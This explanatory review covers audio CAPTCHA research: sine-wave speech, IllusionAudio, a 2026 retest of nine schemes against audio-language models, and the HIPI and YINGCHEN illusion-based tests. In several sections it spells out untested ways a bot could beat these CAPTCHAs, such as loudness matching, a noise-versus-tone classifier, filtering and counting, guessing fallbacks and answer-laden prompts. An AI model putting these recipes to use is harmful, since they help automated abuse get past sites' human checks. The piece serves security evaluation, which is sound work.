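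In *Speech perception without traditional speech cues* (1981), Remez, Rubin and colleagues found that listeners could identify a sentence from three sine-wave tones, even though the result sounded plainly unnatural. But Saldaña, Pisoni and colleagues (1996) found that a different set of sentences was much less intelligible as sine-wave speech.

People who don't know that the sounds are speech often hear only whistles. *Modeling perception and behavior in individuals at clinical high risk for psychosis* compares the first impression to aliens or birdsong, and reports that people understand the sounds fairly well once they have heard the original recordings. In an experiment in *Intelligibility improves perception of timing changes in speech* (Zoefel, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023), only trained listeners heard sine-wave clips as speech.

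Psychologists call this sudden clarity "pop-out". Listeners need to know the right words, but they can read them instead of hearing them. In *Expectations boost the reconstruction of auditory features from electrophysiological responses*, 21 adults rated the clarity of degraded sentences, including some in sine-wave speech. Reading the matching sentence first reliably made the sound clearer, while reading a different sentence or neutral text did not.

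The order in which people hear clear and degraded speech also matters. *Prior exposure to speech rapidly modulates cortical processing of high-level linguistic structure* tested this with noise-vocoded speech, in which bands of noise replace the voice. Hearing the natural recording first made the degraded version clearer, but the effect disappeared when the degraded version came first.

A CAPTCHA that plays only sine-wave speech would therefore turn away many people. To make it usable, the site has to tell visitors the words, but then it can no longer ask them to type those words.

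### How IllusionAudio makes a challenge

IllusionAudio, the design that Ding and colleagues presented in January 2026, solves this problem with a matching task. The visitor hears a clean recording and picks the sine-wave clip that contains the same words. The system prepares each challenge in four steps:

1. A text-to-speech program generates several versions of a short text. The system discards any that last more than two seconds or score too low for loudness and tone. A speech recogniser transcribes the clips, and the system uses any differences from the intended text to revise the prompt for the next round.
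2. A second program converts the remaining clips into sine-wave speech. Its settings are the length of the windows, the distance between them and the number of formants it follows.
3. An "irreversible conversion" lowers the sampling rate of each sine-wave clip by a random factor between 0.5 and 0.8. A clip at 16 kHz would end up between 8 and 12.8 kHz.
4. The site plays the clean clip, followed by a small set of options in random order. The options sometimes include the clean recording itself as a decoy.

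Visitors must play every option before answering, and they can replay all or part of a clip. They don't have to type or spell anything. Someone who doesn't know the word "thimble" may still be able to match two recordings of it, so the task should be easier for non-native speakers than picking real words out of nonsense.

Ding and colleagues tested 30 IllusionAudio challenges with the same five solvers, in the same ten set-ups, that they had used on seven existing schemes. No solver passed any of them. Three people attempted each challenge, and all 90 first attempts succeeded, so the study's practice of recording only the slowest of the three listeners doesn't affect this result.

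Besides the explanations over video calls, those people had a short training session that introduced ideas such as sine waves. The paper doesn't report completion times, which matter because people must play every option.

### A score below chance

Even random guesses should sometimes pass. The paper does not give the number of options per challenge, so the next table shows how a random guesser would do with different numbers of options, assuming only one is correct.

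| Options | Random guesses that pass | Expected passes in 30 challenges | Probability of no passes in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 10 | 0.0005% |
| 4 | 25% | 7.5 | 0.02% |
| 6 | 17% | 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 3 | 4% |

The ten set-ups made 300 attempts in total, and all of them failed. A random guesser would have even a 5% chance of failing all 300 only if each challenge had about 100 options.

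The interface also allows questions with more than one correct option, which are harder to guess. If a visitor had to select every correct option out of four and no others, there would be 15 possible answers, and a random guess would pass 6.7% of the time. Even then, the chance of 300 random guesses in a row failing would be about one in a billion.

The solvers therefore must not have been choosing valid answers at random. They may have returned a transcript or a refusal instead of an option. They may also have picked the clean decoy when there was one, since it matches the reference best. The solvers that transcribe first may have transcribed the clean clip but got nothing useful from the tones. The paper does not break down the wrong answers, so there is no way to tell which of these happened.

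Whatever the cause, an attacker could program a bot to guess whenever the model gives no usable answer. With four options and one correct answer, guessing alone would pass 25% of the time, so a real attacker would succeed at least that often. The 0% describes how these models responded to the researchers' requests. Volcano had the same weakness, since random digits passed more often than the speech services did.

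A site could lower the success rate of random guessing by asking for several matches in a row. Three rounds with four options each would reduce it to 1.6%, which is still above the 1% at which a CAPTCHA counts as broken. The visitor would have to listen to three clean clips and twelve options.

The failures may also have more to do with the models than with sine-wave speech. In *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models*, Kim, Hong and Lee (2026) tested audio-language models on ten auditory illusions and on matching control sounds that produce no illusion. Sine-wave speech was not among the illusions, but two of the models had also been used as solvers for IllusionAudio. Each question had two or three possible answers, and random guessing would get about 46% of the control questions right. Qwen-Audio-Chat got 52% of them right and Qwen2-Audio got 65%. With reworded prompts,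 Qwen-Audio-Chat's score rose to 60% and Qwen2-Audio's fell to 42%.

Models that do poorly on ordinary sounds might fail IllusionAudio because they cannot compare several clips. Ding and colleagues could have checked this by running the same matching task with normal speech in every option. If the solvers had failed that too, the sine-wave conversion would not explain the 0%. The paper also does not report word error rates for the sine-wave clips, which would have directly measured how well the recognisers transcribed them.

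### The attacker hears the clean clip too

Ding and colleagues removed the clean clip to test how much it helped people. Without it, nobody succeeded within two attempts, and 96.67% needed more than three. The paper calls this figure a share of participants, but its scoring rule counts challenges, so it probably means that at least one listener needed more than three attempts on 29 of the 30 challenges. Either way, nearly all of the design's usability comes from the clean clip.

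The attacker also receives that clip, which is short, clear synthetic speech, so an ordinary recogniser should be able to transcribe it. But the attacker may not need the words, because the bot only has to find the option that rises and falls like the reference. This is much easier than understanding sine-wave speech.

Ding and colleagues demonstrated this with a solver that used only loudness, measured as the root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the average squared sample. Without the random downsampling, the solver passed 100% of the challenges. It did not have to recognize speech because the sine-wave conversion preserves the original's pattern of loud and quiet moments.

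With downsampling, the same solver passed 0%. The paper attributes this to the loss of amplitude patterns, but lowering the sampling rate should barely change them. For example, the average squared sample of a steady tone is half the square of its peak value at either 16,000 or 8,000 samples per second.

One possible explanation is that the solver compared blocks with a fixed number of samples. At 16 kHz, a block of 400 samples lasts 25 milliseconds. After the sampling rate is halved, the same number of samples lasts 50 milliseconds, so the solver would soon be comparing different moments in the two clips.

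If that is what happened, the attacker can fix it easily. The bot could divide the clean clip and each option into the same number of equal parts, say, 80, and measure the loudness of each part. It would then discard any option identical to the clean clip and pick the one whose loudness pattern matches best. The random factor would no longer matter, because it changes the number of samples in each part but not the part's relative position in the clip. Ding and colleagues did not test this attack.

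Downsampling a clip from 16 to 8 kHz permanently removes everything above 4 kHz, because a recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate. But the first three formants usually lie below that, so the tones that track them survive. Without those tones, people could not understand the words. An attacker cannot recover the original voice from the tones, but the site has already played it.

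Another untested attack would convert the clean clip into sine-wave speech and compare the result with each option. The attacker would not know the exact conversion settings, but any reasonable ones should produce tones that follow roughly the same path.

A site could make both attacks harder by recording the clean clip in a different voice, so that its timing and formants no longer exactly matched those of the disguised version. People might still recognize the disguised speech, since written words are enough to cause pop-out. The site could also choose options with the same length and rhythm, so that a bot couldn't rule out wrong ones by loudness alone.

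Giving all the options the same rhythm would also test whether people were using the illusion. If one option has three syllables and the others have six, a person can find the match without making out any words. Such shortcuts may partly explain the perfect human success rate, in which case people would do worse once the site removed them.

### Training on sine-wave speech

Ding and colleagues excluded attackers who train a model on sine-wave speech, though they acknowledge that such a model might work. It would be cheap to train, because attackers could take any public collection of transcribed speech and convert the recordings themselves. This would give them unlimited examples with correct transcripts, whereas attackers on the old digit CAPTCHAs had to pay people to label noisy clips.

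Retraining greatly weakened earlier designs, including aaeCAPTCHA. Ding and colleagues suggest changing the sine-wave settings regularly, adding other auditory illusions, or checking how visitors behave on the page. An attacker could prepare for changes in the settings by training on many of them at once, because the site can only use settings that keep the speech understandable to people.

Some evidence suggests that people and recognisers process speech differently. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, compared several recognisers' errors on distorted speech with those of people in earlier experiments. The recognisers followed the human pattern when the researchers shuffled, reversed or stretched the sound, but all of them failed in one condition where people's understanding recovers. The study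 did not include sine-wave speech. The distortions it tested were also outside the recognisers' training data, so it doesn't rule out that training would close the gap.

No other group has published a test of IllusionAudio's security. Bao and colleagues left IllusionAudio out of their November 2026 comparison because its code was not public and they considered it hard to reproduce faithfully.

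## The November 2026 retest of nine schemes, and two based on mishearing

In November 2026, Bao and colleagues tested nine older audio CAPTCHAs on audio-language models and on a single group of listeners. Five were the tasks that Fanelle and colleagues had tried with visually impaired people. The others were aaeCAPTCHA, which uses computed noise; Yeehaw Junction, which damages the speech itself; Volcano, which includes quiet decoy digits; and Meutzner's scheme, which mixes real and nonsense words. The researchers rebuilt each scheme from its published design and generated 100 new challenges for it.

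Seven models attempted the challenges: GPT-Realtime-2, GPT-Audio-1.5, two versions of Qwen3.5-Omni (Plus and Flash), Kimi-Audio, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni and Qwen2-Audio. The researchers used them in eight ways, none of which involved training:

- playing the clip with no other prompt
- adding a written copy of the spoken instructions
- asking the model to listen carefully and check its answer
- explaining how the designers made the sounds
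- asking for the answer an ordinary listener would give
- showing one solved challenge first
- asking one model seven times and taking its most common answer
- asking all seven models once and taking the most common answer

With the first two methods, the best model passed between 27% and 100% of the challenges, depending on the scheme. With the best method for each scheme, the range was 45% to 100%, so a bot would need about two attempts per pass on the most resistant of the nine. On the nonsense words, explaining the design helped the models almost as much as giving them a solved example. The best pass rates were 56% with the explanation and 62% with the example.

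The human results come from 50 adults recruited online, all native English speakers. Each person answered one challenge from every scheme, in random order, and could replay the clips freely. The next table compares their pass rates with those from the original studies. For Fanelle and colleagues' five tasks, the original rates come from the first session, which is closest to a first encounter.

| Scheme | Passed in the original study | Passed in the retest | Median time | Replayed the clip | Satisfaction (1–5) |
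|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 56% | 96% | 25.9 s | 32% | 3.38 |
| Pauses | 72% | 94% | 22.7 s | 18% | 4.10 |
| Math | 83% | 90% | 16.3 s | 18% | 3.34 |
| Character | 89% | 84% | 21.3 s | 34% | 3.06 |
| Nonsense words | 60% | 38% | 41.6 s | 50% | 1.50 |
| Yeehaw Junction | 57–65% (estimate) | 24% | 28.5 s | 74% | 1.66 |
| Control | 32% | 18% | 24.9 s | 48% | 1.96 |
| aaeCAPTCHA | 74% | 12% | 36.6 s | 68% | 1.78 |
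| Volcano | 91% (three of six digits) or 25% (all six) | 6% | 31.3 s | 66% | 1.70 |

Software did better than people on the last five schemes in the table. On the nonsense words, the best attack led by 24 percentage points. The best attack on every scheme succeeded at least 45% of the time, so software also led by at least 21 points on Yeehaw Junction, 27 on the control, 33 on aaeCAPTCHA and 39 on Volcano. People did well on the other four schemes, but these offer little protection because bots can still pass them at least 45% of the time.

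### Why so few people passed

Carelessness cannot explain the low rates, because the same 50 people passed Categories and Pauses more than 90% of the time, and all of them passed three attention checks.

Lack of practice probably explains part of the drop. The workers who tested aaeCAPTCHA each transcribed twelve clips, and Lee and colleagues gave people three Volcano clips each, after they had used a sample clip to set the volume. In the retest, people met each scheme once, among ten other tasks. Fanelle and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly from one session to the next. But lack of practice does not explain the drop for Yeehaw Junction, because the workers in its original study also heard only one clip.

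The rebuilt clips may have been harder than the originals. Yeehaw Junction and Volcano both damage speech until a chosen recogniser returns no text. If Bao and colleagues used a newer recogniser for that step, they would have had to damage the speech more than was needed with the recognisers of 2021 or 2022. The paper doesn't name the recogniser, so this is a guess.

It would not explain the drop for aaeCAPTCHA, whose noise has a fixed limit. Its pass rate fell from 74% to 12%, the largest drop among schemes with a known passing rule. A stricter rule cannot be the reason, because Hossen and Hei accepted only perfect transcripts. Longer phrases cannot be the reason either, because 58% of people passed even their twelve-word clips. Different recordings or louder noise could have caused the drop.

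For Volcano, the passing rule matters most, and the paper does not state it. If the retest required all six digits instead of three, the 6% should be compared with 25%. The 6% comes from only 50 answers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. That whole range is below 25%, so the stricter rule would explain most of the fall but probably not all of it.

The same rule would make the machine result more impressive. If its errors are independent, a solver has to identify about 88% of individual digits correctly to get all six right 45% of the time. The combined speech services of 2021 scored 5%.

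The control's 18% is less surprising, because one of the three original control clips had a pass rate of 17% and the difference from 32% could be due to chance. Pauses, which sets the same task with longer gaps, did far better in both studies. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, and that of Categories rose by more, possibly because the participants were different. Nearly all of Fanelle and colleagues' participants used screen readers and a third lived in India, while the retest recruited only native English speakers and does not report whether they were sighted.

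### Accepting the answer people mishear

Bao and colleagues conclude that designers should stop looking for sounds that people understand better than machines. They propose "reverse-capability verification", in which the site accepts the answer people give when their hearing misleads them.

The idea depends on the difference between two answers to a challenge *x*. The first, *y*\*, is the answer an accurate measurement of the recording would give, which the paper calls the physical ground truth. The second, *y*†, is the answer people most often give. In an ordinary CAPTCHA the two are equal, and the designer hopes people find *y*\* more often than programs do. In a reverse-capability CAPTCHA, the designer picks sounds for which the two differ, and the site accepts only *y*†.

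A program that analyses such a sound correctly fails the test. As models improve, they should recover *y*\* more often, so the test should get harder for them. A program that makes a mistake also fails, unless it makes the same mistake as people. IllusionAudio also uses an illusion, but its correct option contains the words the speaker really said.

The plan needs sounds that mislead nearly everyone in the same way. Bao and colleagues tried 13 kinds on 20 people, who had to use headphones in a quiet place, and rejected any kind for which fewer than 80% gave the predicted answer. That ruled out two well-known illusions. Only 55% reported the missing fundamental, in which people hear a low pitch from its overtones alone, and only 15% heard the Zwicker tone, a faint tone that people may hear after the end of a noise that is missing a band of frequencies.

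Kim and colleagues kept both illusions in their benchmark after checking their sounds on 20 listeners with absolute pitch. The sounds were not identical, but the contrast suggests that whether an illusion works can depend on the listener.

### HIPI: rising, falling, steady or noise

Two CAPTCHAs use nine of the 13 kinds of sound. The first, HIPI ("Human Instinct Pigeonholes It"), plays four seven-second sounds. For each one, the listener types R for rising, F for falling, L for no clear trend or N for noise. All four letters must be correct.

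HIPI uses three types of sound, each in an upward and a downward version:

- **Endless glides.** A Shepard–Risset glissando consists of ten tones spaced an octave apart, all moving in the same direction. In a rising one, each tone fades out near the top of the range while a new one fades in at the bottom. The overall sound gets no higher, but in the pilot everybody heard it rise. The site accepts R or F, and the paper gives the physical answer as L.
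- **Tiny glides.** A tone starts between 3,000 and 5,000 Hz and moves by 20 to 28 cents, about a quarter of a semitone. At 4,000 Hz that is a change of roughly 46 to 65 Hz over seven seconds. Most people hear no clear trend, so the site accepts L.
- **Moving noise.** Broadband noise contains a band of stronger frequencies that slides up or down. A program can measure the slide, but most people just hear noise, so the site accepts N.

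In this example, the visitor has to type FNLR:

| Sound | Physical answer | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Endless glide, downward | L | F |
| Moving noise, upward | R | N |
| Tiny glide, upward | R | L |
| Endless glide, upward | L | R |

A program that reported every physical answer would type LRRL and get all four letters wrong.

### YINGCHEN: how many sounds?

The second test, YINGCHEN ("Your Inner Number Gremlin Counts Heard Events Naturally"), plays ten one-second items with short silences between them and asks how many separate sounds there are. Some items are ordinary bursts of noise. Others are sounds people usually don't hear, either tones at 23 to 24 Hz, near the lower limit of hearing, or noises 65 to 68 dB quieter than the ordinary bursts. The rest are bursts of noise split in two by a silent gap of at most 2.5 milliseconds, and people hear each of these as one sound.

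Here is one possible challenge:

| Kind of item | Number in the clip | Sounds people count | Sounds physically present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Noise with a tiny gap | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Very low tone | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Very quiet noise | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 12 |

The site accepts 5. The physical total is always at least 10 and the accepted answer is always between 2 and 8, so an exact count never passes.

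The researchers also scored the two tests as a pair, requiring a visitor to pass both. The next table gives the human results beside the highest rate any model reached with any method.

| Test | People passed | Best machine rate | Human-machine gap | Median time | Replayed a clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPI | 78% | 19% | 59 points | 51.1 s | 22% |
| YINGCHEN | 90% | 17% | 73 points | 28.6 s | 12% |
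| Both | 76% | 3% | 73 points | 81.7 s | 28% |

The machine rates are far below the older schemes' 45% to 100%. The combined rate of 3% meets Tam and colleagues' 5% standard for security, but not the 1% standard that Abdullah and colleagues used. At that rate, a bot would need about 33 attempts per pass.

The human figure for the pair combines two answers that each participant gave separately, so nobody took the double test as a single task. The double test would take 82 seconds, more than three times as long as Pauses. People also liked Pauses better, rating it 4.10 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 3.10 for YINGCHEN and 2.68 for HIPI.

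### Guessing, with and without listening

YINGCHEN has only seven possible answers. If the generator picks them equally often, a bot that always types 5 passes 14% of the time without playing the clip. The best machine result was 17%, the highest of 50 combinations of model and method. On 100 challenges, a guesser could easily score from 8% to 21%, so the 17% is no evidence that any model could do the task. GPT-Audio-1.5 and Qwen2-Audio passed none of the challenges with the two simplest methods, which is worse than guessing. An attacker could always guess instead, so YINGCHEN could not push an attacker's success rate much below 17%.

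HIPI is much harder to guess. Its six kinds of sound are equally likely, and the correct letter is L for two of them, N for two, R for one and F for one. A bot that always types LLLL passes (1/3)⁴ of the time, or 1.2%. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus passed 19% of the time when given one solved example, which is too often to be explained by guessing.

A bot can match that score if it can tell noise from tones, which takes only a basic measurement of how evenly the energy spreads across frequencies. It types N for noise and L for everything else. That is right for four of the six kinds of sound, so the bot passes (2/3)⁴ of the time, or 19.8%. If it also always types 5 on YINGCHEN, it passes the pair 2.8% of the time, about the same as the best attack in the study.

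With a little more analysis, a program should be able to solve HIPI almost every time. The endless glides have most of their energy around 200 to 250 Hz, and the tiny glides have none below about 3,000 Hz, so the program can easily tell them apart. It can find the direction of an endless glide by following any one of its tones. The paper gives the physical answer for these sounds as "no trend" because the whole pattern repeats, but each tone within it rises or falls, and that direction is the accepted answer.

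YINGCHEN looks even easier. The program could filter out everything below 100 Hz to remove the low tones, then measure the loudness in windows of a tenth of a second, which would be too long to register the tiny gaps. It could then count the stretches within 40 dB of the loudest, which would exclude the quiet noises. Decaptcha found spoken digits in essentially the same way in 2011.

Bao and colleagues did not test any trained solvers, and they recommend that future work do so. An attacker could create unlimited training examples from the published settings, which include the frequency, length and loudness of every type of sound.

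The prompts also left out the most useful information. The prompt that explained HIPI's design described the three types of sound but not which letter the site accepts for each. Another asked for an ordinary listener's answer but did not describe how people hear these sounds. An attacker who had read the paper could put the whole table of accepted answers in the prompt.

The grading was also strict, since the site rejected any answer that included an explanation, even if the answer contained the correct letters or number. A real bot could strip out the explanation before submitting, so some models might do better in practice.

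### Did the models fail by being right?

The argument that progress in AI will strengthen these tests assumes that models tend towards the physical answer. Bao and colleagues checked this by looking at the challenges the models failed.

For HIPI, they counted how many of the individual letters matched the physical answer. A random choice among four letters would match 25% of the time. Of the 49 combinations of seven models and seven methods (leaving out the vote across models), 39 scored below that. Seven of the ten that scored above it came from Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, whose highest score was 44%. Qwen2-Audio scored 0% with four of the methods. It may have typed N every time, which is never the physical answer, or its answers may not have been valid.

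For YINGCHEN, the researchers counted how often a failed answer was too high, since the physical total always exceeds the accepted one. But about half of failed random guesses between 2 and 8 are also too high. Without a solved example in the prompt, only three of 42 combinations had more than half of their failed answers too high, all from Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus.

The rates rose sharply when the prompt included a solved example, reaching 100% for that model. The answer in the example was 8, the highest the site accepts. If a model simply copied it, every wrong answer it gave would be too high, so these results don't show that the models were detecting the hidden sounds.

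Most of the failures therefore look like ordinary mistakes, and a model that makes fewer of them may also be better at working out what people hear. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, one of the newest models tested, did best on HIPI, while Qwen2-Audio, the oldest, never passed. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but seven models are too few to establish a trend.

Kim and colleagues' independent test gives the premise mixed support. On three illusions that arise from the physics of sound or the ear, Kimi-Audio gave the physical answer 88% of the time and the human one 12%. On seven others, including the Shepard tone, that also depend on knowledge or expectation, it gave the human answer 54% of the time and the physical one 28%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Bao and colleagues did not test, gave the human answer 71% of the time on the second group. Always picking the most frequent answer would have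 scored 74%, so part of Gemini's score may come from a bias toward certain answers rather than from anything like hearing.

Rewording the prompt cut Qwen2-Audio's share of human answers on the second group from 34% to 5%. An attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that gets the most accepted answers.

*From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* provides better evidence that models take in sounds that people miss. It describes low-frequency interference that reduced the accuracy of six audio-language models by up to 67 percentage points. Listeners gave the interference an average audibility rating of 1.33, close to the 1.17 for clean recordings. This is consistent with YINGCHEN's use of very low tones, but it doesn't show that models count such tones. An attacker can also filter the tones out before the model receives the clip.

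### Listeners who hear more, or less

Reverse-capability tests create a new problem because people can fail by hearing the sound accurately. A musician who notices that a tiny glide rises will type R and be rejected. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that such people will fail, and that the study's human success rates may not apply to groups whose hearing differs from the participants'.

Volume matters most for YINGCHEN. If the ordinary noises reach the ear at 60 dB, the quiet ones arrive below 0 dB and almost nobody can hear them. If the visitor turns the volume up by 20 dB, the quiet noises reach 12 to 15 dB, which a person with good hearing could detect in a silent room. Whether the very low tones are audible also depends on the equipment, since good headphones can reproduce 24 Hz but small laptop speakers barely can.

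People with hearing loss can make the opposite error, giving too low a number because they miss some of the ordinary noises. Turning up the volume to catch those noises may also make audible the sounds that the site expects nobody to hear. Only three of the 50 participants were 55 or older, and the paper reports nothing about their hearing. In Fanelle and colleagues' study, some participants with hearing problems had trouble even with the deeper voices in ordinary spoken clips.

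The study also reports no results for blind people, the main users of audio CAPTCHAs. They would have to remember four HIPI labels for up to half a minute or type them while a screen reader speaks each letter over the next sound. In YINGCHEN, the screen reader could cover a one-second noise and change the user's count. Users who set the volume to suit their screen reader may also hear a different set of sounds than the designers intended.

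The same people would probably fail repeatedly. In the pilot, about 90% to 95% of listeners gave the expected answer for each of YINGCHEN's three misleading sounds. The example above contains seven of them, so if errors were independent, only about 53% of people would pass it. But 90% passed YINGCHEN, which suggests that the errors came mostly from a few people whose ears or equipment differed. Four of the five who failed it also failed HIPI. The instructions ask for "the number of segments separated by silent intervals", but the site would reject the correct count from someone who can hear the quiet sounds, so a new clip would not help that person.
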